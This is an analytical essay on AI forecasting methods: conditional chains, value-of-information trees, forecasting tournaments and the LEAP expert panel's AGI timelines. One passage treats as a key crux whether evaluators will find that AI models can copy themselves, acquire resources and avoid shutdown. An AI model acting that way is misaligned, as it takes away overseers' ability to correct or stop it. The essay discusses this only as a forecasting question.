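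Forcing the four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced their average error from 23 percentage points to 15. If an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for instance, the researchers took 5 points off each. Averaging the adjusted answers across analysts reduced the error further, for a total improvement of 61%.

Unpacking can push an AI forecast up or down, depending on what the forecaster lists. Suppose a forecaster, asked directly, gives a 55% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Asked about four mutually exclusive ways it could arrive, they give 18% to each, which makes 72%. Asked about four mutually exclusive reasons it might not arrive, they give 15% to each, which leaves 40% for success. If they write out both lists, the total is 132%, which is 32 points too high. Mandel and his colleagues would take 4 points off each of the eight items, bringing the forecast to 56%.

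Unpacking may also have raised the 62% risk of derailment in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, since people might well have given a lower figure if asked a single question about outside events. But the comparison isn't exact, because participants in the experiments judged alternative versions of an event, not steps that must all happen. The experiments also don't always show which answer is better. The separate answers were clearly too high in the tribe problem, but in a forecast about wars and depressions, the single answer might instead be too low because people forget some of the risks.

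### How much evidence niplav found

In *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, the blogger niplav looked for evidence on multiplying conditional probabilities, the method that AI forecasters use, and found very little. The post relies mainly on a 2006 survey of forecasting research, which reported that few researchers had compared split forecasts with a control group. Some controlled studies did find a benefit. In one, people extrapolated a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. niplav thought this was too different from multiplying probabilities to provide much evidence about that method. The survey also warned that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole or people get tired of answering.

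A reader pointed out that the evidence against decomposition was just as weak, and niplav renamed one version of the post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*. Another reader thought any positive finding might just reflect effort, since people who answer five questions spend longer thinking than people who answer one. According to Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, superforecasters break down hard questions, but a reader who looked for a randomised trial of the advice to do so apparently found none.

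Somebody also suggested sport as a counterexample, because the chance of winning the World Cup depends on winning each match in turn. This is a real chain, and presumably a useful one, but there are plenty of past records for each step, as there are for Kaufman's shop funnel.

niplav (2024) then ran a test on GPT-4, using 100 Metaculus questions that had resolved after April 2023. One prompt asked for a probability and nothing else. The other asked the model to list events that were together necessary and sufficient for a "Yes", give each a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiply them. Of all the experiments described here, this is the only one that clearly tested the kind of chain Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used.

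Forecasts made with a chain scored much better than direct forecasts. Their log score, the average logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, was −0.206, against −0.439 for direct forecasts, where 0 is perfect. If these are natural logarithms, the model typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 81% with a chain and 64% without one. niplav had been 75% confident of the opposite result and changed their mind. Their best guess is that chains do push forecasts too close to zero, but that this matters less than the harder thinking they prompt in the forecaster.

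The comparison has two problems. First, the direct prompt told GPT-4 not to explain its answer, so the benefit may have come from reasoning in writing of any kind. niplav gave a 55% chance that telling the model to think step by step would beat the chain. Second, only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "Yes". If the sample was similar, a method that lowers every forecast could score well for that reason alone. The question of transformative AI by 2043 may not share the average Metaculus question's tendency to resolve "No".

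### Later tests with language models

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The table gives the change in Brier score compared with a plain request for a probability, so a positive number means a worse forecast.

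| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | No |
| Think step by step | −0.011 | No |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | No |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) | +0.008 | No |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Yes |

The decomposition prompts made no clear difference, and step-by-step thinking without a set structure did slightly better than either, which fits niplav's guess. These models are now about two years old, and newer ones usually reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to.

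In a second experiment on the same questions, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt written by superforecasters, in which the model had to list two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each were true, and then make a final forecast. This made the Brier score significantly worse, by 0.023. The method resembles the scenario method that worked for the business students, but it left out half of the calculation, because the model never had to estimate how likely the related statements were or the odds of the event if they were false. Its forecasts averaged 50%, higher than the overall average of any model in the experiment, possibly because it had been prompted to assume that various things were true.

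The most favourable recent result comes from the forecasting company FutureSearch. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about events in late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to answer the main question. The sub-questions improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better 94.4% of the time.

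All of the improvement came from calibration. Calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while discrimination got slightly worse. Gemini read the sub-forecasts along with the extra research, rather than multiplying them. Some of that research was two days newer than the research for the main questions. Bosse and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to check that more effort improved forecasts on their questions, and the results suggest it did. But the experiment can't show whether the sub-questions themselves helped, because it had no comparison group with the same amount of extra research on the main question.

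Models also have trouble keeping separate answers consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) illustrates this with an invented forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The paper describes such incoherence as normal when a model answers related questions separately, and proposes having the model consider the evidence for all the questions together. Someone who built an AI forecast by asking a model about chips, robots and regulation in three separate conversations could easily end up multiplying probabilities based on different assumptions about the future.

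Some newer systems split up the evidence instead of the event. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), the forecast starts with prior odds, and each factor multiplies them. If the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 20%, and three factors each double the odds, the final odds are 8 to 4, or 67%. Multiplying the factors this way is correct only if they are independent given the outcome. If all three come from the same news story, the odds should double once, giving 33%. The method's advantage is that readers can see each factor and object to it.

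Combining many separate arguments can also produce far too much confidence. *CHAIN* (2026) describes a system that collects causal chains leading to an event and combines them with a language model's own estimate. In one example, a model's direct forecast was 35%, while the system's 39 causal chains together implied 99.999%. The system blended the chains with its own 60% estimate to get 84%, and the event happened. But one success can't justify a figure like 99.999%. Thirty-nine independent chains would give that figure even if each had only a 26% chance of leading to the event, and chains about a single event are unlikely to be independent.

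A fair test of the AI forecasters' method would give every forecaster the same research and the same time to think, but ask only half of them to multiply the probabilities of the stages. niplav estimated that four people could make 70 forecasts this way in less than six hours. Seventy is probably far too few, because 500 questions weren't quite enough to confirm the improvement that Bosse and colleagues found, and random error would be about 2.7 times as large with 70.

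## Choosing near-term questions that would change a long-range forecast

Besides multiplying conditional probabilities across stages, a forecaster can use them to estimate which events in the next few years would change a forecast for 2043 or 2100, and by how much. Such an event only has to be good evidence about whether the outcome is coming; it doesn't have to be necessary for it. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change somebody's view of a larger question.

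Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They think there is a 30% chance that AI companies' combined revenue will pass some very high threshold in 2029, and they would raise their forecast to 68% if it did. These numbers also fix what they should believe if revenue falls short, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by their chances, have to average 40%:

0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 28% = 20.4% + 19.6% = 40%

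A forecaster at 40% who would rise to 68% on good revenue news should drop to 28% if revenue falls short. If they would stay at 40% instead, the average of their two possible forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would be about 48%, and they should already be forecasting 48%.

A question's value of information is how much its answer would change the forecast on average. The table uses invented figures to compare the revenue question with two others for the same forecaster.

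| Event | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Average change | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue passes the threshold | 30% | 68% | 28% | 16.8 points | 10.4% |
| A dramatic breakthrough next year | 1% | 95% | 39.4% | 1.1 points | 1.0% |
| An AI wins a chess tournament | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

The breakthrough would change the forecast enormously, but it almost certainly won't happen, so the question has a low value.

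The last column uses a logarithmic measure from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods. When a forecast moves from p to q, the size of the change is:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by the probability of each. Learning the outcome itself would give the maximum value, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and dividing by this gives a question's share of the maximum. With natural logarithms, the revenue question has a value of 0.070 and the maximum is 0.673, so its answer would remove about a tenth of the forecaster's uncertainty. The institute prefers logarithms because a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a rise from 15% to 18%.

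### How to build a conditional tree

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this measure to test a way of finding good questions. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The distant outcome was AI-caused human extinction before 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The method would work equally well for the arrival of transformative AI.

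Each interview lasted about an hour and usually went like this:

1. The participant gave a probability of extinction.
2. They thought of events by about 2030 that would make them more worried, chose one that they considered at least 10% likely, and gave a new probability of extinction supposing it had happened.
3. They repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, with the earlier event already in place.
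4. Afterwards, a team of question writers turned each event into a forecasting question with resolution criteria.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Here are three of them, with a popular question from existing platforms for comparison. The figures are averages across the superforecasters who scored the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Extinction risk if it happens | Share of maximum value |
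|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 times as high | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 33% | 2.5 times as high | 1.68% |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens are possible and will soon be feasible at fairly low cost | 39% | 1.9 times as high | 1.37% |
| Platform question: an AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | 43% | 1.1 times as high | 0.27% |

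The full criteria are stricter than these summaries. For instance, the first event would count if AI systems stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

To build a tree with several questions, a forecaster needs a probability for every combination of answers. Seven superforecasters did this for four questions, which have 16 combinations. In a simplified version with two questions, their average estimate of extinction risk started at 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% if experts judged the pathogens feasible and AI also killed more than a million people by 2050 without an effective global response. They gave this combination a 2.8% chance. If neither event happened, the estimate fell by about half.

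Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten-step chain is a tree in which every branch but one ends in a probability of zero. In a conditional tree, each branch can end in a different probability, and the overall forecast is the average of these, weighted by how likely each branch is. Forecasters don't have to claim that any event is necessary, which removes one of the main objections to long chains.

### How much eight scorers can show

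Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. They later spent about 20 minutes each on a smaller set, and McCaslin and colleagues used these forecasts to compare 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving in 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those resolving from 2050 to 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

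The ninefold advantage is less impressive in absolute terms. The average interview question for 2030 would remove about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty, compared with roughly 0.1% for a platform question. The comparison was also biased towards the interview questions, because McCaslin and colleagues picked several of the 13 after the same superforecasters had rated them highly in the quick round, but chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. They drew two other interview questions at random from the lower half, and these scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform questions. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from filtering, which someone could also do with the hundreds of questions already on the platforms.

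One forecaster can also change the results a lot. The question about AI systems restricting people's lives scored highest for 2030 because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored 25% of the maximum. Without it, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the interview questions would be about six times as informative as the platform questions, instead of nine.

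After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two individual questions. The study is reasonable evidence that deliberately looking for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, but it doesn't justify ranking the individual questions. The scores also measure only what forecasters expect would change their minds, so a useless question can score well if they misunderstand what an event would mean.

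The panelists thought extinction from AI was very unlikely. A separate group of 11 experts who were more worried found different questions useful, although only four to six of them answered each one. Questions about 2050 and 2070 were far more informative to them, averaging 5.9% of the maximum, than questions about 2030, which averaged 0.6%. This suggests that their views will be hard to test soon.

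### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Near-term questions might still help people who disagree. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction and hardly persuaded each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute.

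The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, most of them found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and on regular video calls, where opponents summarised each other's views and proposed cruxes. This produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising questions and about an hour on each of four.

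The sceptics' median risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Small changes may also be normal for adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers.

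The best crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The table shows its effect on a typical pair of opponents, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
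| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into about 22%. Weighting the gap after a "yes" and the gap after a "no" by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than now. By their logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%. The gap would shrink only after a "no", since a "yes", the alarming outcome, would push the two further apart.

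The weighted-average rule helps explain why the gain is so small. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of a "yes", each person's expected forecast would equal their current one, and the expected gap would still be 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only because Yael thinks the event is about twice as likely as Blake does. A very good crux therefore needs two people who disagree strongly about whether something will happen soon but agree about what it would mean for the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% otherwise. The answer would end their disagreement, but the participants found no question that came close to doing this.

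Several questions together might close more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts on combinations, so they can't say how much. The best single question for each person would remove about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and about 10% of the median sceptic's.

### Questions that helped less than expected

Some popular topics were nearly useless for this purpose. The question of whether American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value to the median participant in either group. Even an event that sounds important can leave a forecast unchanged. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data files, one participant gave a 15% chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

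The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But if that happened, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight less worried, and four neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI was becoming dangerous. A question's value depends on the outcome being forecast, so a growth question could still be a very good crux for the arrival of transformative AI.

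Each group's best question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic's forecast would not have changed in response to those researchers, so this question would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%. Such questions also explain little, because they leave out what evidence would have changed those people's minds.

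### What the two groups still disagreed about

Most of the disagreement concerned events after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median date by which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected physical work, slow adoption and the many tasks still left to humans to delay this displacement.

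The sceptics and the concerned group also disagreed about how likely AI systems are to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The dispute about multiplying stages also arose here. Sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while some concerned participants argued that survival requires many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities on either list can produce a small number, so the result depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default. Near-term questions can test individual items on each list, but they don't settle which list to start with.

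### Whether participants updated as they had said

None of these questions had reached its deadline by December 2026, so a question could have resolved by then only if the event happened before the deadline. The METR question can't resolve "no" before the end of 2030, and "no" is the answer that would bring Blake's and Yael's forecasts closer together.

The question about deep-learning revenue has probably become more likely to resolve "yes" since the superforecasters gave it 33% and the worried experts 17%. Anthropic's sales, at least, have grown much faster than the question requires. But revenue across the whole industry has to keep doubling every two years until 2030.

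McCaslin and colleagues suggest a follow-up study to see whether forecasters change their views as they predicted once questions begin to resolve in 2030. Since August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has let anyone forecast the extinction question, four of the best indicators and the matching conditional questions. When an indicator resolves, observers can compare the new extinction forecast with the earlier conditional one.

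The early evidence on how forecasters update is mixed. During the adversarial collaboration, many concerned participants said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Yet three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the growing response from governments and the public after GPT-4's release, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. The inconsistency may be smaller than it looks, because on a separate question, the group's median risk estimate was 18% with AI regulation and 28% without it.

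The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study also changed their minds unexpectedly. Their average estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, mostly because two of the seven who answered again roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or simply thinking through the 16 combinations, may have caused the change.

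Some conditional forecasts changed without any news when participants spent more time on them. One question asked about two separate incidents by 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median risk of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, below their starting forecast, when they spent an hour. Such incidents would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting. Participants apparently gave the government response more weight when they had longer to think.

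## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

Most of the questions that could change a forecast for 2100 won't resolve until 2030 or later. But forecasters have also predicted many nearer-term outcomes, such as benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

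Participants went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could revise their forecasts along the way. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At first, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best AI would score above 55% in 2024 on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. Google's Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, but many of them may not have heard about it before making their first forecasts. Their final forecasts were much higher, though still too low.

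By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual AI results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
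| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts' benchmark forecasts may be better than they look. If 25% is the chance they gave to an MMLU score at least as high as the real one, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result that high a quarter of the time. The superforecasters' misses are harder to explain by chance, and both groups were badly wrong about the Olympiad. All four results were surprisingly high, but they have a common cause, so the misses are closer to one mistake about the pace of AI than to four separate ones.

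Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. This may help explain why they were not more accurate overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect optimism about technology in general.

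Experts and superforecasters both beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula.

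The institute also checked whether participants' near-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy score covered subjects as different as hydrogen prices and maths benchmarks, so it is an imprecise measure of how well someone understands AI. A link might still exist for AI questions alone. For now, neither the worried participants nor the sceptics can cite their record in this tournament as a reason to trust their forecasts for 2100.

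More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had already seen forecasters underestimate AI in the same way. In August 2021 he commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Its forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also expected slower progress.

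In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, then compared them with those of other groups.

| Forecasters | Steinhardt's assessment |
|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | About as good as Steinhardt, perhaps slightly better |
| Steinhardt | Slightly too high on MATH, somewhat too low on MMLU |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Too low, but better than the superforecasters |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Too low |
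| Hypermind forecasters | Reasonable on MATH, far too low on MMLU |

The tournament hadn't included questions about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants by their forecasts for 2024. Each group had given a score that it thought the best AI had only a 5% chance of beating. By August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave AI a 50% chance of beating the superforecasters' figure for MMLU and a 30% chance of beating the experts'. The tournament's results later supported his view that the experts had done better than the superforecasters on AI.

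This comparison is small, covering only two benchmarks and one year, and its judge was also a contestant. Some of the differences may have little to do with skill. The tournament's AI experts may have heard about Minerva sooner, and one participant recalled that Hypermind's software had limited how wide a range people could enter, which would have made their forecasts too confident. But Hypermind's forecasters did worse despite having an extra month of information, including Steinhardt's published predictions. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

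Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, which let him check whether his forecast had been right for the reasons he gave. The MATH score rose by 18 percentage points, to 69.6%. He had listed several likely sources of improvement, and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. Most of them did contribute, but he had forgotten that developers usually train bigger models on more data.

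Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code. People disagreed about whether such a result should count in future years. One Metaculus question had banned calculators, which can make some competition problems trivial, but Steinhardt's version may not have included the ban.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a fixed panel about AI every month, and it plans to continue for three years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everybody answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

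The panel's first three surveys showed little sign that economists were more sceptical about AI than other experts, or that people in the industry were more optimistic, despite their reputations. When the institute compared the four kinds of experts with each other, only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

The panel made its AGI forecasts in April and May 2026, and the institute published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also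 gave the likely year, assuming that happened.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the unconditional forecast:

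| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, though this is approximate because the table combines medians that may come from different people. The forecasts also include any delay before a majority of the panel recognises AGI. If sceptical panellists take five years to change their minds, the date will fall five years after the technology arrives.

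Another question is closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture. In spring 2026, experts gave AI an average 35% chance of reaching at least level 9, and superforecasters gave it 31.5%. Both averages are noticeably higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap could come from comparing an average with a median. Panellists may also think AI could transform society without beating good professionals in every occupation, or they may not have compared their two answers.

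In summer 2025, the panel had answered the same question about impact. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were mostly small, but 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than a full level.

In the panel's next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both systems. But a ban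 after release could matter just as much as one before it to somebody estimating whether regulation will delay transformative AI.

### How the panel's forecasts have done so far

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, collected many of the early results. Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. The table compares several forecasts with what happened, using his figures and the institute's.

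| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | For the end of 2026, experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
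| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of programming problems. This result is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. Even so, the median expert had not expected a score of 33% until 2030.

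Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but several were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The actual score reached 94% in September 2026. He blames two mistakes. He had assumed progress would fall between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one afterwards, but the faster trend continued. He had also thought in percentage points, although a benchmark score often goes from 10% to 20% about as quickly as it went from 2% to 4%.

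The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In summer 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026, according to Todd. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054, and Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

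The usual scoring method hides the size of this error. The panel's 60% forecast was on the right side of 50%, and its Brier score is a respectable 0.16. But a forecaster who gave 60% by 2040, and thought the problem equally likely to be solved in any year if it was still open, would have given the first year only about a 6% chance. A score can show that a forecast of a date was much too late only if the forecast includes several deadlines or a full probability distribution.

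Any early list of failed forecasts will also consist mostly of underestimates, even if the panel turns out to have made as many overestimates. Events can prove a forecast for the end of 2026 too low as early as May, but nobody can be sure that it is too high until the deadline. The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions are better evidence because they had fixed dates. Todd also credits the forecasters with correctly expecting little effect on GDP and employment by now, which matters more for transformative AI than any benchmark score.

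Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He says events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His claim is hard to check because the leaders rarely give resolution criteria.

### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report misstated its most quotable result. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the report wrongly described as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

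In November 2025 an online critic pointed out that panellists had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to be impressed enough to choose "rapid" anyway. This forecaster should answer the institute's question with 23%, despite believing there is no chance of rapid progress. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

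If p is the chance of rapid progress, the expected vote share is:

Expected share = p × (share if progress is rapid) + (1 − p) × (share if it isn't)

The table shows what an answer of 23% would mean under different assumptions about how the panel would vote.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
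| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The vote share equals the probability in the top row, where everybody agrees about what happened. Such agreement is unlikely from a panel that already disagreed about the present. One of the report's authors said that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025, while the critic thought the same scenario described something close to AGI.

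Asking people to predict a vote lets the institute count the votes in 2030 and reward the most accurate panellists. The author first defended reporting the answers as probabilities, but by 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question from 2026 avoids the problem, because panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

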